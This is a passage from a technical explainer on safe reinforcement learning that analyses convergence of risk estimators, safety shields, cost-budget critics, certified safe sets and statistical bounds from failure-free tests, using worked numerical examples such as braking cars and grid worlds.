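Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their update, which gives blocked actions a value of zero, converges even if the mask changes during training and blocks the wrong actions at first. The values converge with probability one to those the agent would have learned with the correct mask, under assumptions that include the usual conditions on step sizes and visits.

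Early mistakes do no lasting harm. If the mask makes its last mistake at update 50,000, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning with a fixed mask from then on. Its starting point is poor, but the remaining step sizes still add up to infinity, so later updates can correct the early mistakes. An action whose true risk lies exactly on the threshold causes more trouble because even a tiny estimation error can switch it between blocked and allowed.

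The risk estimate influences the task policy, but it does not depend on which actions that policy prefers, because it assumes that a separate safety policy takes over. This also helps learning converge.

### An estimator that follows the agent's policy

Many estimators instead predict what will happen under the agent's own policy. This creates a loop, because the estimate changes the action values, the values determine the policy, and the policy determines what the estimate should be.

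The policy can change abruptly even if the values change smoothly. In the braking example, a car 100 metres from the obstacle can stop with 25 metres to spare. Suppose the agent values braking at 5.00 and keeping its speed at 4.99. It brakes, and the safety value of its policy is 25. If the value of keeping its speed rises to 5.01, the agent keeps its speed instead, and the safety value of its policy drops below zero. An arbitrarily small change in the action values can cause the same drop if the two values are close enough.

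In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues build this loop into the learning target and analyse it. Their agent learns two functions. The first, Y, is the safety value of the current policy π, with the discount that Fisac and colleagues introduced:

Y(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), E[ Y(s′, π(s′)) ] }

Here d is a disturbance, such as a push, from an adversary that sees the agent's action before choosing, and π includes the choices of both. The second function, Q, combines the task and safety:

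Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, g(s) } + γ · min{ r + E[ V(s′) ], Y(s, a, d) }

V(s′) is the value of the agent's best action in the next state when the adversary responds with the worst disturbance. If the safety margin and the safety value are both large, they don't determine either minimum, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)r + γ(r + E[V(s′)]) = r + γE[V(s′)], the ordinary Q-learning target. If the safety value is low, it caps the joint value, however large later rewards are.

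Each equation is a contraction if the other function stays fixed, for the same reason that Fisac's equation is. Averaging over the possible next states does not change this.

The argument fails when both change. In this example, γ is 0.9, the margin is 10 and the reward is 1. In the next state, the agent can go slowly, with a joint value of 5 and a safety value of 10, or go fast, with a safety value of −2. The table shows the update for two nearly identical estimates, assuming that Y is always correct for the current policy.

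| | Joint value of going fast is 4.99 | Joint value of going fast is 5.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice in the next state | Slow | Fast |
| Safety value of the next state | 10 | −2 |
| Safety value of the present action | 10 | −0.8 |
| New joint value of the present action | 5.5 | −0.62 |

The update moved the two estimates from 0.02 apart to 6.12 apart. A contraction with γ = 0.9 would have left them at most 0.018 apart. This rules out a proof of convergence by contraction, but learning may still converge.

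### Letting the safety value learn faster

Rao and colleagues deal with the loop through two-timescale learning, which uses larger step sizes for the safety value than for the joint value. The step sizes βₙ for Y and αₙ for Q must both satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and αₙ/βₙ must shrink to zero. With βₙ = 1/n^0.6 and αₙ = 1/n^0.8, for example, the safety value's step size is ten times as large as the joint value's after 100,000 updates. The policy then changes so slowly that the safety value can nearly catch up with it.

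Ties between actions remain a problem, because the policy can keep switching between two equally good actions whose safety values differ. The proof therefore follows a set of possible safety values and averages their long-run effect on Q. It uses a differential inclusion, an equation that allows several directions of movement at each point.

A safety estimate can also learn more slowly than the policy. Ganai and colleagues describe two earlier methods that also order their learning speeds. In Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2022), the value functions learn fastest, followed by the policy and then a multiplier that sets the weight of safety in each state. The multiplier grows without limit in states where no policy can avoid a violation. Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (2023) adds an estimate of the lowest achievable probability of failure, which learns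 more slowly than the policy. This estimate has to follow improvements in the policy, whereas Y has to evaluate the current policy. Both earlier methods are proven to converge with probability one, but only to a locally optimal policy, which small changes cannot improve.

### What the theorem covers

In their main theorem, which applies to finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove that the joint values approach a set of optimal functions with probability one. Each of these functions gives the correct values to actions that keep the system in the safe set, and leads to a policy that chooses only such actions and earns the most reward they allow. The functions can differ in their values for states outside the safe set, and actions that leave it only need a sufficiently negative value for some disturbance. Training may therefore never settle on a single table, but this does not affect the agent's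 safety or reward.

The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the values stay bounded and that the learning targets be correct on average. In a random system, targets computed from single recorded steps may not be correct on average. Suppose r + V(s′) is 10 or 0 with equal probability and the safety value is 5. The equation takes the minimum of the safety value and the average of r + V(s′), which are both 5, so the result is 5. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives 5 or 0, which averages 2.5.

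The safety value must also be negative for every action that leaves the safe set, under at least one disturbance. Learning must end up near joint values that already separate these actions from the safe ones. The theorem shows that such values then remain safe and become optimal, but it does not show that training from an arbitrary start will reach them.

Finally, the designer must multiply the safety margin by a large enough factor K. Without it, the cap could distort the values of safe actions. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy can earn up to 100, but a safe state with a safety value of 0.1 would cap its joint value at around 0.1. The agent would then try to increase its margin instead of its reward. The sufficient factor is:

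K* = (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ)

R_max is the highest reward, and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value of any safe state under the policies that the theorem considers. In the example, K* is 1,010, which raises the lowest cap to 101. If δ is zero, no finite factor is enough, but the loss of reward still approaches zero as K grows if keeping a tiny extra margin reduces the reward only by a tiny amount. Rao and colleagues advise setting K as high as is practical but warn that large factors can make training numerically unstable.

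The theory also gives a rate for part of the process. In the idealised equation that the updates approach, the distance to joint values that separate safe from unsafe actions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far. With γ = 0.99, this bound halves when t reaches about 69. Reaching that t takes about 700,000 updates of every table entry if αₙ = 1/n^0.8, and about 10³⁰ if αₙ = 1/n. Both step-size sequences satisfy the conditions for convergence, so a guarantee of convergence may be of no practical use.

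### Results with neural networks

Rao and colleagues also built a neural-network version, called JointSAC, and tested it on eleven simulated control tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. In eight of them, the robot had to stay below a speed limit. The team trained each method five times and tested each trained agent in 300 runs.

The table compares average reward and cost per run on five tasks for JointSAC, a safety filter, and three constrained methods. The safety filter overrides a separately trained task policy near the edge of the safe set. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the constrained methods, adjusts a penalty on cost to meet a limit.

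| Task | JointSAC: reward | JointSAC: cost | Filter: reward | Filter: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 999 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 506 | 0.60 |
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,783 | 0.00 | 986 | 0.01 | 2,214 | 152.87 |
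| Walker, speed limit | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 | 1,583 | 1.56 |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03 and rounded to 0.00 in seven of the eleven tasks. The filter also had a cost of 0.00 in seven tasks. Its main disadvantage was its reward, which was lower than JointSAC's in ten tasks. Rao and colleagues argue that a task policy trained without regard to safety keeps pushing the agent against the safety boundary, where the filter's interventions make the agent move jerkily.

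The average cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 across the five training runs, which suggests that nearly all of the cost came from one run. A designer who trained PPO-Lagrangian only once would probably have missed the problem.

Training curves for four of the speed-limit tasks show JointSAC settling at high rewards with costs near zero. This is evidence that the method works on these tasks, but the theorem does not explain it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the guarantee that safe joint values stay safe. Small costs remained in four tasks, and a value printed as 0.00 could still include a few violations in 1,500 runs.

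### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

Learning can diverge even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the model scores the risk of state A as w and that of state B as 2w. A always leads to B, and B leads to a safe end, so the correct weight is zero. With γ = 0.9, the learning target for A is 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w, which is higher than the current score of w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update for A raises both w and the next target by 8%. After 100 such updates, an initial error of 0.001 has grown to 2.2. If the model caps its scores at 1, it ends up giving A a risk of 0.9 and B a risk of 1, although both are safe.

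Updates for B prevent this if they are frequent enough. Their target is zero, so each one cuts w by 40%. An agent that starts in A always passes through B, so both appear equally often in its own recordings and w shrinks to zero. The error grows only if fewer than about one update in eight comes from B. This could happen if the data come from another policy, or if the designer draws most training examples from a selected set, such as past failures.

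The error can grow only when three features combine: the states share a weight, the target for A contains the model's own estimate for B, and the data do not match the agent's behaviour. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. A table would store A and B separately, so updating A would leave B unchanged. Labels from complete recordings would give A a target of zero. But Recovery RL and the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues have all three features, because they use neural networks, bootstrapping and stored data from earlier policies. Such methods often train well, but no general theorem guarantees that they will.

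Neural networks also forget, whereas a table entry keeps its value until the agent visits that state again. Ganai and colleagues list forgetting among the reasons safety is hard to guarantee within a limited number of training steps, even for methods proven to converge.

An agent is most likely to forget rare failures, and failures become rarer as it improves. Suppose a replay buffer holds the last million steps and training draws batches of 256. If the agent fails once in 10,000 steps, about one batch in 39 contains a failure. If it improves to one failure in a million steps, only about one batch in 3,900 does. An agent that keeps forgetting and relearning a danger, as Lipton and colleagues saw in their games, never converges, even though its training looks stable for long stretches.

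### How fast constrained methods converge

Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on how far the return of their conservative method is from the optimum after T policy updates. With high probability, the gap is at most:

log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K · (λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT)

|A| is the number of actions, η is the learning rate, and λₜ is the weight of the safety constraint after t updates. K is here a constant that depends on the failure limit χ and on how much each update may change the policy. The first two terms also apply without a safety constraint, and they shrink in proportion to 1/T. With γ = 0.99, the second falls to 0.1 after 100,000 updates.

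The last term accounts for how much the safety constraint can hinder learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that it stays under control because the weights λₜ decrease during training. But if the weight falls from 1 to 0.1 and stays there, the sum of the weights keeps growing with T, and the term levels off at 0.1K/η instead of vanishing. This is realistic because the weight normally stays above zero when the constraint prevents the agent from earning more reward. K can also be large. With γ = 0.99 and a policy-change limit of 0.01, the paper's formula allows values up to about 5,600. In the experiments, stricter failure limits slowed the growth of task reward, as the theory predicts.

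A second theorem bounds the total number of failures when the designer tightens χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. After T steps, total failures grow no faster than √(|S||A|T), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Because this bound grows more slowly than T, the average failure rate tends to zero, although the total can keep growing. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 100,000 failures in the first million steps and a million in the first 100 million, which limits the average failure rate to 10% and 1% respectively.

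### Converging to an unsafe answer

Learning can also converge as the theory predicts and still produce an agent that crashes. One possible cause is the discount, which in Fisac's equation can make a path to certain failure look better than a safe one.

The joint operator can run into this problem too. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the safety margin is 1 everywhere except at a failure, where it is −1. One action earns a reward of 1 per step but always leads to failure after 20 steps. Another is always safe and earns 0.5 per step. The formula for K* gives 11, so the designer multiplies the margins by 11. The safe action then has a joint value of 5. The fatal action has a joint value of 10 − 21 · 0.9²⁰, or about 7.4, so the fully trained agent chooses it.

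This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a negative safety value for every action that leaves the safe set. Discounting makes the fatal action's safety value positive, and multiplying it by K cannot change its sign. A larger K does lower the joint value, much as a larger crash penalty would. With K = 110, the agent avoids the fatal action but would still take one that leads to failure after 40 steps.

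An estimator can converge perfectly and still be wrong if its labels are wrong or its data are unrepresentative. For example, it can learn the gap rule's labels, which don't account for skids, or braking distances that hold only on dry roads.

A faulty mask is especially hard to correct. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* points out that errors in an approximate shield can rule out the best safe actions. If a fixed shield wrongly blocks braking in some state, Q-learning converges to the best policy that never brakes there, and further training never reveals the mistake.

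## What safety guarantees can and cannot be given

A safety guarantee can mean that failure never happens, that its probability stays below a limit, or that average cost stays below a limit. A limit on average cost still allows single runs with many violations. A limit on the probability of failure at each action can allow a higher probability of failure over a whole run, because a run contains many actions.

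Guarantees differ as well in when they apply and what they assume:

| Basis | Promise | When | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a known model, zero-risk actions only | Failure never happens | During training and after | The model is correct and a zero-risk action exists at the start |
| Shield from an uncertain model | Limited probability of failure per run | During training and after | The true model lies within the estimated ranges |
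| Conservative risk critic | Limited probability of failure for each new policy | During training | The critic overestimates risk by enough and the policy changes slowly |
| Critic with a cost budget | Limited average cost | During training and after | The critic's largest error is small |
| Set certified on held-out data | Limited probability of leaving the set within N steps | Once certified | Known features and fresh data |
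| Failure-free tests | Limited probability of failure per run | After training | Use resembles the tests |

### Shields computed from a known model

With a correct model of the environment, a program can calculate the risk of every action before training starts. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python tool that does this. It defines the risk of action a in state s as:

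risk(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest achievable probability of failure from s′)

An action's risk is the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer tested the tool in two small grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a collection of test environments. In the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles near lava and had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent fell into the lava only a few times, averaged over five training runs each. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed that the opponent would make the worst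 possible moves and allowed only zero-risk actions. The shielded agent consistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded one never learned to.

A threshold of zero gives the strongest guarantee. If an action has zero risk, every state it can lead to also has a zero-risk action, so an agent that starts with one can always choose another. A positive threshold gives no such guarantee for the whole run, because the risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the agent may take another risk. Under a 1% threshold, an agent could take 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of immediate failure, and it would then fail with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Under a 0.1% threshold, the probability over 100 such actions could still be 9.5%. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this is true only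 of single actions.

The software generates the model from the same description as the grid world, so the two always match, but nobody has such a description of a public road. The software also has to list every state, which restricts it to small problems.

### Why a safe shield has to block some safe agents

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a shield can limit the risk of a whole run. It starts with an existing design that blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. If the factor is 2, the agent can move from a state with a 1% risk to one with 2%, then 4%, and so on. Six such steps raise the risk to 64%, and the shield allows every one.

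Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can keep every agent within a limit on the probability of failure without ever interfering with an agent that already stays within it. They use an example much like the following. A coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal door only in the left room stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with either agent has to allow the fatal door in both rooms. But then it also allows an agent that takes the fatal door in both rooms, and that agent always fails.

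The shield observes only one path, so it must assume what the agent would have done on the others. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere, so in the example it allows both fatal doors. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour elsewhere and blocks both, even though the limit permits some risk. A third kind, which Heck and colleagues call saturated, allows the fatal door in one room and blocks it in the other. Allowing any further policy would break the limit.

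Heck and colleagues found in experiments that pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as a shield that permits only the safest choices, while optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly and instead build shields step by step from recorded histories. These shields respect the limit at every stage and gradually allow more actions, but a permissive one can require a very large set of histories.

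### Shields for uncertain models

Engineers who lack an exact model can estimate one from recorded steps. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a set of plausible values for the transition probabilities instead of a single value for each. Their shield must keep the risk below the limit for every model in that set.

Relying on a single estimate of risk is dangerous when data are scarce. Suppose an action fails 2% of the time and the records contain 50 attempts. There is a 36% chance that none of them failed, in which case a shield based on observed frequencies would treat the action as risk-free. With no failures in 50 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, so a shield that uses this limit would still block the action if the designer allowed a risk of only 1%.

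This caution requires a lot of data. Even a harmless action must be tried 299 times without a failure before the upper limit on its failure probability falls below 1%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, a simple correction raises the requirement to almost 1,000 attempts for each.

The shield works with a violation budget, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. Before each action, the agent divides this budget among the states that could follow. Suppose the budget is 10% and an action leads to state A with a probability between 30% and 50%, and otherwise to state B. The agent may assign 20% to A and nothing to B, because the total risk is then at most 0.5 × 20% = 10%. A shield that used a single estimate of 40% would allow 25% for A. If the true probability were 50%, the total risk would then be 12.5%.

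Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all models in the set. This is consistent with the result about the two rooms because here the agent has to declare in advance what it will do. To use the fatal door on the left, the agent assigns its whole budget to the left room, and the shield then blocks the fatal door on the right.

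The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%, both while the agent learns and afterwards. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of the datasets that could be collected would produce an estimated set that does not contain the true model, and a shield built from one of these may allow too much risk in every run. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator, unless engineers can show that it matches the real system. In experiments, the team's shields stayed within the limit and allowed higher returns as the number of samples grew, while shields based on single estimates sometimes exceeded the limit.

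### The failure bound for a conservative critic

A learned risk critic needs no model, so a guarantee has to rest on how accurate the critic is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who train their critic to overestimate risk, prove the best-known bound of this kind. With high probability, the new policy after each update fails with a probability of at most:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

The symbols have the following meanings:

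- χ is the probability of failure that the designer allows.
- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate of the previous policy.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much riskier the new policy's actions are than the old policy's.
- δ limits how far one update may change the policy.
- ε is the largest true difference, in any state, between the average risk of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's.

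The proof assumes that every action passes the critic's check, but the check is strict. With γ = 0.99, a failure limit of 3% and a measured failure rate of 2%, an action passes only if its predicted risk is at most 0.0001. After a round with too many failures, no action can pass, so the assumption fails.

The second assumption is that the error ζ is small. According to the paper, ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. However, the error of an average normally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. If a policy fails in 3% of episodes, a measurement over 100 episodes is typically off by 1.7 percentage points, which is more than half of the 3% limit in the main experiments.

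The last term of the bound covers the change in policy. The designer cannot calculate ε before an update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues replace it with its largest possible value, which they give as 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. To bring the term down to 0.01, ε would have to be about seven in a million, so the old and new policies would have to be almost equally risky in every state.

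The critic's overestimate is supposed to cancel this term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues calculate that the failure probability stays below χ if:

Δ > 2√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ) · ζ

For the same γ and δ, the right-hand side is at least 28. Risk scores lie between 0 and 1, so the critic can overestimate the difference between two scores by at most 2. The condition can hold only if δ is below about 0.00005, which requires far smaller policy updates. But the overestimate comes from the difference between successive policies, so as smaller updates make the policies more alike, the training weight α needed to satisfy the condition grows without limit.

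The proof also uses an inequality for discounted totals, but the paper presents the result as the undiscounted probability of failure. In the experiments' 500-step episodes, a failure at the last step would count for only 0.7% as much as one at the start if γ = 0.99.

With these settings, the theorem does not explain the low failure rates in the experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap. They say that the theory cannot account precisely for the critic's early errors, which they see as the main reason for the failures at χ = 0, and that a bound on the probability of failure still allows some failures. A limit of zero also makes the check almost unusable, because only actions with a predicted risk of exactly zero can pass before the first failure, and no action can pass after a round with any failures.

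### A cost budget enforced by a critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines the budget idea with a learned critic. Its method, ProSh, needs no model. A backup critic estimates the lowest total cost the agent can still achieve after each action, and a backup policy tries to achieve it. The agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget to go with it. If the proposal would exceed the current budget, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average cost within the budget.

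Suppose the remaining budget is 0.1, the agent proposes an action with an estimated cost of 0.3, and the backup action has a cost of 0.05. Ignoring discounting, the shield lets the agent take its own action 20% of the time and the backup action 80% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. A shield that evaluated each action separately would have to block the agent's action completely.

If the starting budget is x₀ and is at least as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, the main theorem limits the expected discounted cost to:

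x₀ + 2Δ_b/(1 − γ)

Here Δ_b is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the budget. That may be acceptable when the budget is 10 and each violation is minor. But if the only cost is a cost of 1 for a crash, which ends the run, adding 2 to the budget permits a crash in every run. To limit the extra crash probability to 1%, Δ_b must be at most 0.00005.

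Δ_b can be large even when the average error on test data is small, because a single badly estimated state can determine it. The bound is weakest at the start of training. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, but a new critic that is off by 1 in some state adds 200 to the bound. The paper lists cases in which Δ_b shrinks to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with enough exploration, but that exploration itself incurs costs. A designer can leave a margin by starting with a budget below the true limit, but choosing the margin requires some idea of the critic's error.

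Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks, training it three times on each. Costs stayed below the permitted 10 throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involved driving in circles without crossing a boundary. The results were weaker in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The average cost was below the limit of 5 in both, but in one the spread between runs extended above it. Two competing methods earned more reward on these tasks but exceeded the limit, and the only method that was clearly safe on both earned almost no reward.

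### Certifying a safe set on separate data

Another approach is to learn a set of safe states and check it with data that played no part in the learning. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set of states from which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They assume that each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The method works as follows:

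1. The agent learns its task under an initial shield, and the program records its steps.
2. The program starts with all the permitted states and estimates the probability of staying among them from each one. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger where there are fewer relevant data.
3. It removes the states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation until no more states drop out.
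4. It collects fresh data with a fixed policy and uses them to test the proposed set once.
5. If the set passes, it replaces the old shield.

Separate data are necessary because a search tends to pick sets that look safe by luck. If a designer tests 20 unsafe sets and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require new test data for every update, or separate batches set aside in advance. Even so, 20 certificates with 95% confidence each do not give 95% confidence in all 20; each would need 99.75%.

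The test data must also come from a policy that does not depend on the current shield or on what the agent has learned, so the latest safety improvements cannot protect the machine while it collects the data. A designer could use the initial shield instead, but then the data may contain little information about states outside the initial set. The program relies on the assumption about features to make inferences about such states, so if the assumption is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too.

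The horizon N matters as much as ε. With a one-step horizon and ε = 0.01, the agent may have up to a 1% chance of leaving the set at each step, so its chance of staying inside for 100 steps could be as low as 37%. To guarantee a 95% chance of staying inside for 4,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.000013.

Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on a modified Mountain-Car task with two state variables, three actions and a grid of 6,000 points. With a DQN agent, the number of training runs without a violation rose from 9 out of 30 to all 30. It rose by the same amount with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the values of the actions the agent actually takes. With the shield, the number of agents that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 for DQN but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. The shield may have blocked some manoeuvres that build up speed for the hill. The experiment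 supports the method in practice but does not test its stated confidence, because the team tuned the allowance for uncertainty by hand.

Engineers can also use data held out from training to set the alarm threshold of an ordinary estimator, with a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose they have 99 held-out doomed states from separate runs and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest danger score. If a new doomed state comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability that it falls below the threshold and the alarm misses it is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the estimator is poor, although a poor one will raise many false alarms. The limit no longer holds once the agent's policy changes and leads it into other kinds of doomed state.

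### What failure-free tests show

Engineers can also treat a trained agent as a black box and simply count failures. If it fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without failure | Upper 95% bound per run |
|---|---|
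| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The 30 violation-free runs in the Mountain-Car experiment are compatible with a violation in almost one run in ten. If a test of 3,000 runs has no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. If one run has a violation, the bound is about 0.16%.

A bound of 0.1% on the chance of a crash per run can still be far too high. If each run is a 200-second drive, the bound allows one crash every 56 hours of driving, or about one every eight weeks for someone who drives an hour a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs, which is easy in a fast simulator but slow on a road.

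The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test drives were on dry roads, but one drive in 100 in actual use is on ice, where the car crashes half the time. The overall crash rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound. A test with the right proportion of ice would have included about 30 icy drives, and even if none of them ended in a crash, the bound for ice would still be 9.5%.

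The result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Retraining changes the policy, so the count has to start again. Testing one agent also does not show that the same training procedure will produce another safe one, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed.

### What no method can guarantee

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot be sure of learning without a failure. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons. In one possible world the left button is fatal, and in the other the right button is. Before the first press, the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it presses the left button with the same probability, q, in both. It fails with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them its chance of failure is 50% or more.

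Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures are impossible if the agent learns only from a signal that marks failures. Strictly speaking, such an agent may be lucky and never fail, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. An agent with prior knowledge that waiting is safe could avoid failure forever by only waiting, but it would never learn what its other actions do.

The same reasoning applies to states outside the training data. Two worlds can match at every recorded step but differ in the risk of an icy bend that no recording includes. An estimator trained on the recordings gives the bend the same score in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Methods that measure uncertainty can avoid classifying the bend as safe, as Hashimoto and colleagues' allowance is meant to do. To classify it as safe, they need an assumption that links it to the recorded roads, such as known features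 or a limit on how quickly risk can change from one state to the next.

A guarantee also cannot cover a hazard that is missing from the definition of failure. In the MiniGrid experiment with lava, the shield enforces a property that covers only lava. If someone added the patrolling opponent to that world, the shield would not prevent it from catching the agent, even though the guarantee about lava would still hold. A learned estimator has the same limit when its labels omit a hazard, as the gap rule's labels omit skids.

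### How much a verified fallback restores

Engineers can give the agent some safety knowledge before it starts learning, such as a fallback action that they have verified or a small set of states that they know to be safe. Hashimoto and colleagues compare several families of methods and list what each needs in advance. Some need a recovery policy or a way to reset the system. Others need an initial safe region and an assumption about smoothness, or a model of the dynamics that matter for safety.

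In the braking example, suppose engineers have verified that the car can always brake at 6 m/s², and it makes one decision per second. At 30 metres per second, the monitor lets the car keep its speed only if it will still be at least 75 metres from the obstacle at the next decision, because that is its full braking distance. From 110 metres the car may continue, since 80 metres will remain. At 80 metres the monitor makes it brake, and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. The car does not hit a stationary obstacle that it detects in time, whatever the agent proposes and however badly its estimator performs. This guarantee holds from the first day of training, but it covers only this kind of collision.

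The guarantee depends entirely on the verified braking rate. If ice limits braking to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 31 metres per second that starts to brake 80 metres from an obstacle will hit it at more than 20 metres per second. The engineers could instead assume 3 m/s² everywhere, which would limit the car to about 22 metres per second with 80 metres of clear road ahead, even before any allowance for reaction time. The guarantee would then also hold on this ice, but the car would have to drive more slowly on every dry road.

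Learning can recover some of that speed. The car can safely measure its grip by braking hard when the road is clear for 300 metres, then relax the limit if the grip is good. But the measurement covers only that stretch of road, so keeping the relaxed limit means assuming that the next stretch is similar. Some questions cannot be tested safely in this way. Driving over a small part of a weak bridge, for example, does not show whether the bridge will hold the vehicle's full weight.

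The safety guarantee also weakens if a learned estimator decides when to use the fallback, because it may switch too late, as one did in the cart experiment of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues. Engineers therefore have to verify the switching condition as well. The estimator may trigger the fallback earlier than that condition requires, provided switching early is safe, but it must not trigger it later.

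Many machines have no simple fallback. A car can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Hashimoto and colleagues object to methods that assume an emergency action is available, because they consider this assumption unrealistic for many physical systems. Even a good fallback works only against the failures its designers anticipated. Full braking keeps the car from hitting the obstacle ahead, but the lorry close behind may then hit the car.
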